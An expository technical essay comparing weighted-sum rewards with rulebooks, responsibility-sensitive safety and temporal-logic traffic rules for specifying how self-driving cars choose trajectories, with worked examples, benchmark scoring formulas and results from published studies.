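# Rulebooks, responsibility-sensitive safety and temporal-logic traffic rules compared with weighted-sum rewards for self-driving cars

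## Driving objectives and why they conflict

A driving specification defines good driving precisely enough for a computer to apply. Every self-driving car needs one, and writing it is hard because the things people expect of a driver can conflict. Suppose a car comes upon an obstacle in its lane, too late to stop. The road beside it is empty, but reaching it means crossing a solid line, which drivers may not do. The car must either hit the obstacle or break a traffic rule by swerving. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) discuss a case of this kind in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, describe a less urgent case, in which the car can wait behind a broken-down vehicle or leave its lane to pass it. Here the lane rule conflicts with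 progress instead of safety.

Real cars run into both sorts of conflict. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo car that swerved into the next lane, and nearly into oncoming traffic, when a scooter rider fell onto the road in front of it, and a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to go round a large puddle. The Waymo left its lane to avoid hitting a person, while the Tesla, on Chang and colleagues' reading, did so to spare its passengers some discomfort. An engineer may well want to allow the first manoeuvre and forbid the second, and the specification has to make that possible.

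Designers usually specify driving objectives with a weighted-sum reward. They score each objective (safety, progress, comfort, legality), multiply each score by a fixed weight and add up the results. Three alternatives are well developed. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a model from the company Mobileye, defines safe distances and how a car must respond once it no longer has them. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating conditions that measured quantities must meet over time, and researchers use it to write traffic rules as formulas.

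### Where a specification enters

The motion planner is the software that decides how the car moves. It generates candidate trajectories, compares them and picks one to drive, and it repeats this as the scene changes. In front of the obstacle, the candidates might be to brake hard in the lane, to brake while steering over the line, or to swerve at full speed. Not every planner separates these steps. In a neural network that turns sensor data directly into steering and acceleration, much of the comparison happens during training.

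Designers can specify good driving through the reward used in training. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe the standard scheme in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*. At each time step the system observes its surroundings, acts and receives a number, the reward. Training searches for the way of acting with the highest expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Everything the designer wants has to go into those numbers. The fast-driving reward in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines terms for the passenger's request, traffic rules, the speed limit and collisions. Its collision penalty is very large so that avoiding a crash will take priority over the other objectives. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine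 Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026), the reward averages the scores of the traffic rules that apply to the scene, with a small bonus for the fraction satisfied and a penalty for departing from what an expert driver did. It has no explicit term for comfort, smoothness or finishing the trip.

A planner can also use a specification while driving, as a cost to minimise when choosing among candidate plans. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so the same weighted sum can serve as either. *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues) reviews planners that add weighted measures of rule satisfaction to the cost, and others that impose the rules as constraints, which remove candidates before the planner compares them. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and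 Knoll, 2025) gives the examples of a minimum following distance, d ≥ d_min, and a planner that disables overtaking wherever it detects a no-passing zone.

Finally, a specification can be used to test a car, even by someone who does not know how the car makes decisions. Chang and colleagues note that CommonRoad, nuPlan and NAVSIM, three common benchmarks for planners, combine objectives such as clearance, progress and comfort into a single weighted score. A tester can also use a different form of specification, such as ranked rules, to evaluate a car whose planner uses weights.

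### Terms for comparing trajectories

A *trajectory* is the car's path and speed over a period of time. It also includes the motion of other road users where a rule refers to them. The car's own path isn't enough to judge its driving, because the same swerve may be harmless when the next lane is empty but cause a collision when a motorcycle is in it.

A *violation score* is a number, zero or more, for how badly a trajectory breaks a rule; zero means full compliance. Censi and colleagues use a speed limit of 45 km/h as an example. A score that could only be 0 or 1 would show whether the car ever exceeded the limit, but would give a car already over it no reason to slow down a little. They suggest counting the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess. These two measures can rank the same trajectories differently. A car that spends two seconds over the limit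 and peaks at 50 km/h scores 2 on time alone, while a car that spends four seconds over it and peaks at 47 km/h scores 4. Multiplying by the largest excess changes the scores to 10 and 8, which reverses the ranking.

Chang and colleagues met the same difficulty in practice. By default, they score clearance from other vehicles by the worst encroachment along the trajectory, but adding up all the encroachments instead can change which trajectory ranks higher. They first scored staying on the drivable surface by the area of the car outside it. That area stops growing once the whole car has left the road, however far it then travels, so they added a term for distance. These scoring choices partly define good driving before anyone sets a weight or a priority.

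A *hard constraint* is a condition a trajectory must meet to be considered. If "never cross the solid line" is a hard constraint, the swerve is ruled out and the planner is left with the collision. If "never collide" is a hard constraint too, no options remain. Censi and colleagues avoid this by treating no outcome as infeasible, so the car must take the least bad option even when every option is bad. *Minimum-violation planning* means choosing the trajectory that violates the rules least, according to their priorities, when no trajectory satisfies them all. For an unavoidable collision with a person, Censi and colleagues propose scoring the kinetic energy transferred to the human body, so that continuing to brake improves the score even after the car can no longer stop in time.

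A *trade-off* means accepting more of one violation in return for less of another. For example, a car might add two seconds to its trip to pass a cyclist with an extra half metre of room, a rate of four seconds per metre.

With several rules, each trajectory has a list of scores, and the planner needs a way to rank the lists. A *pre-order* is a ranking in which every item is at least as good as itself, and in which a is at least as good as c whenever a is at least as good as b and b is at least as good as c. It may contain ties and may leave some pairs incomparable. Suppose one trajectory passes close to an obstacle but stays in the lane, and another leaves more room by crossing the line. If nobody has ranked clearance against lane keeping, neither trajectory is better. Censi and colleagues value this freedom because a regulator can fix only the priorities that matter and leave the rest to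 developers. Halder and colleagues see a drawback, because several incomparable trajectories can remain and the car still has to follow one of them.

A *lexicographic order* compares trajectories on the most important rule first and uses lower rules only to break exact ties, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before the next. If each trajectory is written as a pair, collision score and then line-crossing score, with lower scores better, then (0, 3) beats (1, 0) but loses to (0, 2). Even (0, 300) would beat (1, 0), because the order has no exchange rate between rules. The order can compare any two lists of scores, and only identical lists tie. In Halder and colleagues' example of the broken-down vehicle, the trajectory that collides comes last of five. The winning trajectory passes the vehicle and returns to its lane, beating one that gets slightly further along the road but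 never moves back.

### Proving, checking and searching

A written specification also makes it possible to check whether a car meets it. *Verification* means proving that a property, such as "the car never crosses a solid line", holds for every starting position and every move by other drivers that the model allows. The proof is only as reliable as the model's assumptions. Mehdipour and colleagues point out that some vehicle-following methods assume the leading car drives at constant speed, and a proof based on that assumption may not hold when a human driver ahead brakes.

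*Monitoring* checks one recorded or running trajectory against the property, so a clean result applies only to that drive. An offline monitor goes through the log after the drive and reports each crossing. An online monitor runs while the car moves. Manas and colleagues describe systems that check the planned trajectory before the car executes it and reject the plan if it breaks a rule.

*Falsification* is an automated search, usually in simulation, for a case that violates the property. Chang and colleagues write their test scenarios as programs with ranges in place of fixed values, such as the speed of the other car or the distance at which the car under test begins to brake. A search procedure tries combinations of these values until the car violates the property. One such case proves that the simulated car can fail, but the search may miss failing cases, so finding none proves very little.

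All of this assumes that the property being checked is the right one. For example, a car could pass every check that it never crosses a solid line and still drive into an obstacle.

### Why traffic law does not settle the matter

The law is the obvious source for the right property. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules (UN News, 2026). But that duty is only as definite as the traffic rules themselves, which legislators wrote for people.

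Much of the wording in traffic law is vague. A car's computer works with positions, speeds and accelerations, while the law uses phrases such as "maintaining safe distance". Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, found formal monitoring nearly impossible until someone bridges that gap. To write motorway rules as formulas, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, had to draw on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions as well as the German traffic code. German drivers have a rule of thumb for a sufficient distance, half the speedometer reading in metres, which gives 50 metres at 100 km/h. Using that distance in a formula is a reasonable choice, but another team could defend a different one.

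The rules also have exceptions, which vary from place to place. The Hong Kong Transport Department tells drivers that they may cross double white lines to avoid an accident or when a police officer directs them to. *Demarcation Lines*, an information sheet from Montreal's police (SPVM), lists a fine of $200 and three demerit points for crossing a solid line, with an exception for a driver whose way is blocked or closed. Hong Kong's exception for avoiding accidents covers an emergency swerve, but it does not obviously cover passing a broken-down vehicle that endangers nobody, which the Montreal exception plainly does.

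Manas and colleagues describe a framework for writing exceptions into traffic rules in layers. For example, a base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and an exception above it lets the car cross with caution to pass a stalled vehicle. This works well for exceptions that somebody has foreseen, but Halder and colleagues object that rules conflict in too many combinations for anyone to list them all. Their objection is the main practical argument for giving the car a general way to resolve conflicts while it drives.

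Traffic codes seldom rank their own rules, and even minor rules can conflict. Nevada requires a driver outside business and residential districts to signal for at least the last 300 feet before a turn, and forbids travelling more than 200 feet in a centre turn lane before turning left. On one reading, nobody who turns from such a lane can obey both rules, and the code does not rank one above the other. Human drivers improvise, and in serious cases they can plead necessity, the legal defence that breaking a rule prevented a greater harm. A court weighs that plea after the event, but a self-driving car's planner needs the priorities beforehand, either as numbers or as a ranking.

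### Comparing, bounding and expressing

The four approaches address partly different problems. A weighted sum and a rulebook both compare trajectories, so either can rank the swerve against the collision, though a rulebook may leave some pairs unranked. RSS limits what the car may do. It defines when a situation has become dangerous and what the *proper response* is, such as braking at no less than a stated rate. It does not rank the actions within those limits, so a car that uses RSS needs another method to choose between a brisk drive and a timid one.

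STL is a language for writing rules and doesn't determine their content. An engineer can use it to write "never cross the solid line" as easily as "cross only when the lane ahead is blocked". A formula also has a *robustness* value for each trajectory, which is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. The size of the value measures by how much. Robustness can be used in a reward or a cost, and the formula can also serve as a constraint or a monitor.

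Researchers often combine approaches that do different jobs. Halder and colleagues write rules in STL and rank them lexicographically inside one planner. Chang and colleagues arrange their violation scores, many of them attached to STL formulas, in a rulebook that they use to test other people's planners. Mehdipour and colleagues report work that encodes RSS in STL so that existing tools can check recorded traffic against it. Censi and colleagues claim that a rulebook can capture the concept behind RSS by ranking collisions that are the car's fault above collisions that others cause. That seems right about blame, but the ranking alone doesn't include the safe distances that make RSS a boundary.

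A rulebook can include weights. Where two rules have equal rank, Censi and colleagues allow a developer to merge them into one by adding their scores with positive coefficients. Fixed weights and strict priorities compete only when both are used to make the same choice. If they favour different trajectories, the designers must decide which ranking the car will follow.

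## The case for a single weighted score

A weighted sum can settle any comparison. It gives each trajectory one number, so of any two trajectories either one scores higher or they tie. The formula is

R(τ) = w₁r₁(τ) + w₂r₂(τ) + … + wₙrₙ(τ),

where τ is the trajectory, each r is the score for one objective and each w is that objective's fixed weight. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, write it with four objectives: safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between their objectives.

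Standard reinforcement learning needs a single number, because with separate scores it is often unclear which of two results is better. Some methods train on several objectives and combine them afterwards, which lets a designer change the weight on fuel when the price of petrol changes. But Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that someone often still has to choose the weights before the car can drive.

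A single score also makes uncertainty simple to handle. The planner multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Suppose that pulling out now saves four seconds, worth 4 points, but carries a 2% chance of having to brake hard, which loses 50. The expected loss from braking is 1 point, less than the 4 gained, so the car should go. Decision theory supports this procedure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of a single number. Their theorem doesn't show that this number is a weighted sum of safety, progress, comfort and legality, so it is weaker support for adding those scores together.

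Most of the papers that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed in 2024 added the reward terms without weights. The reviewers object that this gives safety the same priority as progress. But an unweighted sum still sets priorities through the size of each term. Choosing a collision penalty of 100 and a speed reward of at most 1, for example, is already a decision about priorities. Fewer papers used explicit weights, mostly tuned by hand. Li and colleagues nonetheless describe the weighted linear combination as typical.

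### Where the weights come from

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written down a linear reward and adjusted it by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. The resulting weights suit the learning algorithm and scenes used in tuning, and may not suit others.

Engineers can also use inverse reinforcement learning to estimate weights from human driving. In the simplest version, they measure the same objectives on each recorded drive and on other trajectories the driver could have taken, then look for weights that give the driver's choice the highest score. If a driver accepts two seconds of delay to give a cyclist another half metre, a metre of clearance is worth at least four seconds to that driver. If the same driver won't accept five seconds for the half metre, a metre is worth at most ten, and many such choices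 narrow the range.

Learning the weights from driving records works best for trade-offs that drivers make every day. Ordinary records contain very few crashes, so any sufficiently large collision weight will fit them about equally well, and the data constrain the most important weight least. Knox and colleagues add that traditional versions of the method learn only the weights, so a designer must still choose the objectives, and that there is no obvious way to check the learned reward without already knowing the right one. Using a neural network to learn the whole reward avoids the first problem but not the second.

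Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every objective in money, which would make separate weights unnecessary. Some of the prices already exist. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life to price small reductions in the risk of death. If a passenger's time is worth $18 an hour, saving ten seconds is worth five cents, which would justify an added risk of death of about one in 230 million. An ordinary weighted sum with defensible prices can therefore set a strict safety standard.

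### Benchmarks that multiply as well as add

The main benchmarks for planners no longer rely on addition alone. NAVSIM, which scores planners on recorded driving scenes, uses this formula in its first version, as *Driving on Registers* (2026) sets out:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12.

NC falls from 1 to ½ or 0 when the car causes a collision, and DAC falls from 1 to 0 when it leaves the drivable area. TTC is 1 if the car always stays more than a set time away from a collision, and C is 1 if acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits. EP measures progress from 0 to 1. The terms in the bracket can compensate for one another, but the whole score is zero if either NC or DAC is zero.

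nuPlan, the older benchmark on which NAVSIM modelled its score, has the same structure. Its multiplied terms cover collisions the car causes, the drivable area, driving direction and a minimum of progress. Its weighted terms are progress and time to collision (5 each), the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). nuPlan computes a score for each scenario, then for each type of scenario, and then a final score for the planner.

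The second version of NAVSIM's score, called EPDMS, multiplies by two more terms, driving direction and traffic lights. It also replaces the comfort term with lane keeping and two measures of comfort, each with weight 2, so the divisor becomes 16. *WAM Flow* (2026) instead gives lane keeping and one comfort term a weight of 5 each and divides by 22, so published EPDMS figures may not be comparable. The Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS Metrics* also describes a filter that removes the penalty for a failure when the human driver in the recording failed in the same way.

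CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* uses another form of penalty factor, 1/(1 + Σcⱼnⱼ), where nⱼ counts infractions of type j and cⱼ reflects their severity. With a coefficient of 1, the first infraction cuts the factor from 1 to ½, the second to ⅓ and the third to ¼, so each infraction lowers the factor by less than the one before.

Multiplication gives a serious crash the lowest possible score on any single trajectory, but good driving in other scenes can offset the crash once the benchmark averages the scores. Under PDMS, a perfect drive scores 1, a crash scores 0, and an otherwise faultless car that stands still where it could have driven scores 7/12, or 0.58. A planner that crashes in 5 scenes out of 12 and drives perfectly in the rest therefore has the same average as one that never moves. Multiplication also can't distinguish between violations that each reduce the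 score to zero. Under EPDMS, running a red light and hitting another car can both do this, although they are not equally bad.

These choices also affect how cars learn to drive, because developers use the benchmark's scoring terms in training. Li and colleagues describe fine-tuning that uses a predicted PDMS as the reward. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) trains a network to imitate both human drivers and rule-based scores. It adds terms for traffic lights, lane keeping and a further measure of comfort because NAVSIM's original terms missed some unsafe behaviour. Its largest version scored 91.0% on NAVSIM. CaRL, another system in Li and colleagues' survey, mainly rewards route completion, and it ends the drive or multiplies the reward by a penalty factor when the car commits an infraction.

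### Rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

Knox and colleagues devised eight sanity checks for a driving reward. Four of them detect definite faults:

- the reward pays for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, instead of for results (a practice called reward shaping, which is safe only under certain conditions);
- it ranks two trajectories in the opposite order to nearly everyone;
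- it tolerates more risk of a crash than people would;
- it has a loophole, such as a reward for progress that a car can collect by driving in circles.

The others are warning signs: a missing objective, an outcome counted twice, weights tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. Thirteen used reward shaping. One penalised lane changes, for example, which discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. For nine of the ten papers studied in detail, they could compare a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine rewards scored the crash higher.

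Suppose a reward function subtracts 100 for a collision and 0.1 for each second of delay. Ten seconds of delay and a 1% chance of a collision then both carry an expected penalty of 1, so the car will accept a crash risk of up to 1% to save ten seconds. A certain collision carries the same penalty as a wait of 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes. If an obstacle blocks the road for longer than that, the car gets a better total by driving into it. Discounting later penalties can hide the problem. With a discount factor of 0.99 per second, even an endless wait adds up to a penalty of only 10, so the car stays where it is.

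The risk at which two options score the same is an indifference point. Knox and colleagues calculate it by comparing a parked car with one that sets off and may crash:

G(parked) = (1 − p)·G(arrive) + p·G(crash),

where G is the total score and p the probability of a crash. They solved this for each of the nine rewards and converted the answers into kilometres per collision. No reward required safer driving than their rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The strictest would still have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, which makes the comparison unfair to it. The ten papers date from 2017 to 2020 and describe research systems, so the result is evidence about how researchers wrote rewards at the time and says little about the cars companies now operate.

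A defender of weighted sums can answer that these rewards had badly chosen weights, and that the same formula with better weights would pass the checks. In the example above, raising the collision penalty from 100 to one million cuts the acceptable collision risk for saving ten seconds from 1% to one in a million. But a high penalty can teach an unskilled car that the best policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues propose starting with a low collision weight and raising it to its true value as the car's driving improves. Large weights would at least correct the errors that the checks exposed, though whether large enough weights can reproduce a strict priority is a separate question.

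Some faults are in the objectives themselves, and changing the weights won't fix them. Suppose the reward measures progress as the fraction of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway then has the same expected progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Most passengers would much prefer the second taxi. The designer has to redefine progress, perhaps as the value of the drop-off point to the passenger, but the car seldom has that information.

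### Rare crashes and the variance of learning

A penalty of one million creates its own difficulty, which *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) described a year before the same three researchers proposed RSS. In the paper's example, a car learns to overtake. A drive that ends in an accident scores −r, and any other drive scores between −1 and 1. Accidents with probability p lower the expected score by pr. When pr is small, a reckless car that completes more overtakes can score higher on average than a careful one. To hold the accident rate down to p, the designer must therefore make r much larger than 1/p.

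That makes the scores extremely uneven. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that their variance is at least pr² − (pr + 1 − p)², or about pr² when r is large. Suppose the accident probability p is one in a million and the penalty r is one million, just equal to 1/p. Accidents then subtract 1 point per drive on average, but the variance is about one million and the standard deviation about 1,000. Estimating that average to within 0.1 would take roughly 100 million drives. They want p to be about one in a billion, which makes the variance larger still.

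Policy-gradient methods update the network after a batch of drives, and drives with scores further from zero change it more. With these numbers, about 99% of 10,000-drive batches contain no accident, so the car learns nothing from them about avoiding one. When an accident does occur, its score of minus one million outweighs all the other drives in its batch. A common remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the usual score, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline is just as hard to estimate. It also takes at least 1/p drives on average to see a single accident, whatever the algorithm.

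Their own solution keeps the weighted sum but takes safety out of the learning. A learned component chooses what they call desires: a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to each nearby vehicle or go ahead of it. A second component, which doesn't learn, turns the desires into a weighted cost and finds the trajectory that minimizes it while obeying hard constraints. One constraint keeps the car on the road, and another keeps it away from any place that another vehicle occupies at nearly the same time. They tried the design on a junction where cars merge from both sides. They used proprietary software and data, and call the result a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment.

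The variance argument is convincing against using a weighted sum to teach a car to avoid rare accidents by waiting for them to happen. It is weaker against a planner that uses the sum to score candidate trajectories while driving. If the planner has an estimate of each trajectory's crash probability, it can multiply that estimate by the crash penalty without needing a sample of crashes. Estimating such small probabilities is also hard, but that is a prediction problem. Designers who want the car to learn can reward it for lowering risk before any crash occurs, which gives it a signal on every drive.

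### A risk-aware reward

Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) tried this approach in *Balancing Progress and Safety*. They argue that a penalty applied only at collision gives the car too little information about the actions that led to it, and that adjusting the weights can't fully make up for this.

The reward has several levels. When the drive ends, the reward depends only on the result: up to 50 points for reaching the goal, −50 for leaving the road, and between −25 and −50 for a collision, depending on speed. At every other step, the car receives a weighted sum. Traffic rules, progress and risk each have weight 1, driving style (speed and lane position) has 0.25, and comfort has 0.0625. The levels follow the idea of a rulebook, but the weights combine them into a single number. Rulebooks often rank progress last, but the designers gave it a high weight because a car that gains little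 from moving may learn to stay still.

The risk term is the new part. The designers define an oval zone around each nearby vehicle or obstacle. The penalty is 1 at the point of contact and, directly ahead, falls to 1/16 at the edge of the zone. Half of the term uses fixed clearances, and the other half uses distances adapted from RSS, which grow with speed and allow for a vehicle ahead braking as hard as it can. For vehicles on crossing paths, the second half uses the time to collision instead. Only the most dangerous vehicle or obstacle counts at each step.

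Abouelazm and colleagues trained cars in the CARLA simulator to cross junctions without traffic lights, then tested them on three junctions not used in training. The table compares the full reward with the same reward without the risk term, at three traffic densities.

| Traffic density | Collisions, without → with risk term | Off-road exits | Successful drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
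| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

The paper reports that collisions fell by 21% on average. Its table shows that this is a drop of 21 percentage points, or about two fifths in relative terms. Part of the drop came from cars leaving the road far more often instead of hitting other vehicles. Counting both kinds of failure, the improvement is between 9 and 15 percentage points. That is still substantial, and it supports the claim that a denser safety signal helps a car learn. However, the paper compared the reward only with reduced versions of itself, and even the best car collided in nearly one drive in five.

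The new term also leaves the penalty for a crash low. A successful drive ends with a reward of 50 points, and a collision at top speed ends with a penalty of 50. If we count only these final points, a car that crashes at top speed on half its trips and succeeds on the rest averages zero, the same as a car that never sets off.

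## The case for ranked rules: rulebooks

In a rulebook that ranks collision avoidance above progress, no amount of progress can make up for a worse collision. Censi and colleagues developed rulebooks at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company that one of them, Emilio Frazzoli, had co-founded. It later became Motional, according to the author biographies in the paper *CODEI* (2025). In 2019 nuTonomy's production software used about 15 rules to drive in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups.

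### From ranked rules to ranked trajectories

A rule is any function r that gives a trajectory x a violation score r(x) of zero or more. An engineer can write the function by hand, derive it from a logical formula or learn it from recorded driving. It can also measure something no law requires, such as comfort or trip length. A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a pre-order that ranks them by importance.

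The ranking of the rules then determines a ranking of the trajectories. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y). In words, every rule on which x does worse must rank below some rule on which x does better. If x is at least as good as y but not vice versa, x is strictly better. If neither is at least as good as the other, they are incomparable.

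For example, if collision avoidance outranks both lane keeping and comfort, a car that brakes hard and crosses the lane line to avoid a crash ranks above one that stays in its lane and crashes. The first car does worse on lane keeping and comfort, but it still ranks higher because it does better on collision avoidance, however hard it brakes and however far it crosses the line.

Censi and colleagues prove that this ranking of trajectories is a pre-order, so strict preferences never form a cycle. Suppose x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, but x does worse than z on some rule. Then on that rule either x does worse than y or y does worse than z. In either case, the trajectory that does worse must do better than the other on some more important rule. If x also does better than z on that rule, the proof is done. Otherwise the same reasoning leads to a rule that is more important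 still. Because the rulebook is finite, this process must end, and it can only end at a rule on which x does better than z.

*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives examples of the three relations that the pre-order allows between rules. Avoiding collisions has strict priority over using turn signals correctly. Staying on the drivable surface and respecting lane direction have equal rank. The safety of property and the safety of animals are incomparable, because nobody has ranked one against the other.

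Equal rank does not by itself allow trade-offs. If two trajectories tie on every higher-ranked rule, and one does better on the first of two equal rules but worse on the second, the trajectories are incomparable, just as they would be if the two rules were unranked. A designer can still rank an unranked pair later, whereas equal rank is a decision that neither rule outranks the other.

### Scoring violations that the car can't avoid

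A rulebook doesn't treat any trajectory as infeasible, so the violation scores matter most when the car can't avoid breaking a rule. Suppose the speed limit is again 45 km/h and the speed rule outranks progress. With a yes/no score, all trajectories that exceed the limit tie on the speed rule, and progress then favours the fastest. If a car has to speed up briefly to clear a junction, continuing at 80 km/h therefore ranks above slowing down again. Scoring the time spent over the limit gives the car a reason to slow down, but it treats two seconds at 50 km/h the same as two seconds at 80 km/h. To distinguish them, the score must also count how far the car exceeds the limit.

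Finer scores weaken the lower-ranked rules, because those rules only break exact ties, which are rare on a continuous scale. If a speed rule measures violations to the hundredth of a second, a comfort rule ranked below it will rarely affect the choice among trajectories that speed. Later versions of rulebooks ignore differences below a threshold, which gives the lower rules more influence.

### Four trajectories past an obstacle

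Censi and colleagues work through a small example with an obstacle in the car's lane. The car has four possible trajectories and four rules. For simplicity, three rules have yes/no scores, where 1 is a violation. The fourth is the length of the path, and shorter is better.

| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: runs up to the obstacle and stops there | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
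| b: squeezes past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c: crosses the line to leave more room | 0 | 1 | 0 | third shortest |
| d: crosses the line on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Blockage has the highest priority and path length the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, and at first neither outranks the other.

Trajectory a loses to all the others. It has the shortest path and stays in the lane, but b, c and d all do better on blockage, which outranks everything else. Trajectories c and d tie on the three higher-ranked rules, so c wins on its shorter path.

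Trajectories b and c are incomparable under this definition. Trajectory b does worse on clearance, and c does worse on lane keeping. Blockage is the only rule ranked above either of these, and the two trajectories tie on it, so neither can make up for its violation by doing better on a higher-ranked rule. The same reasoning applies to b and d. The rulebook ranks the other four of the six pairs.

Adding one more priority settles both comparisons. If lane keeping outranks clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a, and the car squeezes past. If clearance ranks higher, the order is c, d, b, a, and the car crosses the line.

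Censi and colleagues also tried both rankings for passing a stationary vehicle, using the planner of nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe. They replaced the yes/no clearance rule with the score max(0, C₀ − l), where C₀ is the desired sideways distance and l is the smallest distance along the trajectory. When lane keeping ranked first, the planner kept the whole car inside the lane and accepted a gap smaller than C₀. When clearance ranked first, it moved the car across the lane boundary.

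### Adding detail without overturning earlier choices

Ranking lane keeping against clearance is an example of *priority refinement*, which adds a priority between two rules that had none. It is one of three operations that Censi and colleagues define for making a rulebook more specific.

*Rule aggregation* merges two rules of equal rank into one. The new score must increase whenever either of the old scores does, and a weighted sum with positive weights meets this condition. So a developer who doesn't want a strict priority between lane keeping and clearance can give them equal rank and merge them into w₁ × lane keeping + w₂ × clearance. In the example, b then scores w₂ and c scores w₁, so b wins if w₂ is smaller than w₁. If the weights are equal, b and c tie on the merged rule, and b wins because its path is shorter. The weights have no effect outside this rank, so trajectory a still comes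 last however large they are, because blockage ranks above the merged rule.

nuTonomy's planner used such a sum for a car that had to change lanes before turning left at a junction, with a stationary vehicle in the way. One score measured how late the car changed lanes and the other how much it turned, and the sum was ζ + cτ, where ζ is the lateness, τ the turning and c a fixed weight. Changing c changed the path the planner chose. With c at zero, turning cost nothing, so only lateness mattered. Setting this weight is the same tuning problem that designers of weighted rewards face, but a poor choice can affect only this rule and those below it.

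The third operation, *rule augmentation*, adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

Censi and colleagues prove that if a rulebook ranks one trajectory strictly above another, so does any rulebook derived from it by any number of these three operations. Adding a priority or merging rules also preserves ties. Adding a rule at the bottom can break a tie, because two trajectories with the same scores on all the old rules may differ on the new one. The new rule can't settle an incomparable pair, because that would take a more important rule.

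The guarantee fails if a developer inserts a rule higher up. In the version of the example where lane keeping outranks clearance, b ranks ahead of c. Suppose someone is standing beside the obstacle, close to b's path, and the developer adds a rule about keeping away from pedestrians. If the new rule goes at the bottom of the rulebook, b stays ahead because lane keeping already decides between them, but if it goes just above lane keeping, c moves ahead. The developer probably wants this change, but it means that nobody can still rely on the old order.

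Adding the new rule without ranking it against the others doesn't preserve the old order either, because it makes b and c incomparable. If the developer later merges the new rule with lane keeping, the weights can put b or c first.

### What proponents claim for the ranking

Wongpiromsarn and Konstantin Slutsky, who both worked on the 2019 paper, restated the case for rulebooks in *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, an Iowa State University article about a paper they published with Frazzoli in February 2026. Wongpiromsarn objects that a weighted score treats all goals as if a car could trade them against one another, and hides the trade-offs in a single number. She says safety should be "a hard limit that the system never crosses", but a rulebook makes safety the first priority, not a limit. As she explains in the same article, a hard constraint gives a car no guidance when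 it can't be met. A rulebook still ranks the options in that case, so the car will choose a collision if all its other options are worse collisions.

Her point about hidden trade-offs is stronger. When every rule has its own rank, the highest-ranked rule on which two trajectories differ decides between them. If a car crosses the line to pass a parked van, an investigator can check that clearance was the deciding rule and that it outranked lane keeping. In a weighted sum, every term that differs contributes to the result. A planner that uses weights can still keep good records, though. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that only approximates the priorities with widely spaced weights, but logs how far it relaxes each rule at every planning step. With a strict ranking,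 the log could also name the rule that decided each choice.

Wongpiromsarn proves a weaker result for rulebooks with unranked rules. If an alternative would have carried less risk than the chosen trajectory on one rule, beyond what that rule allows, it must have carried more on another rule that is not lower in priority. An engineer explaining why the car didn't take the alternative can therefore always name a rule on which the alternative was riskier.

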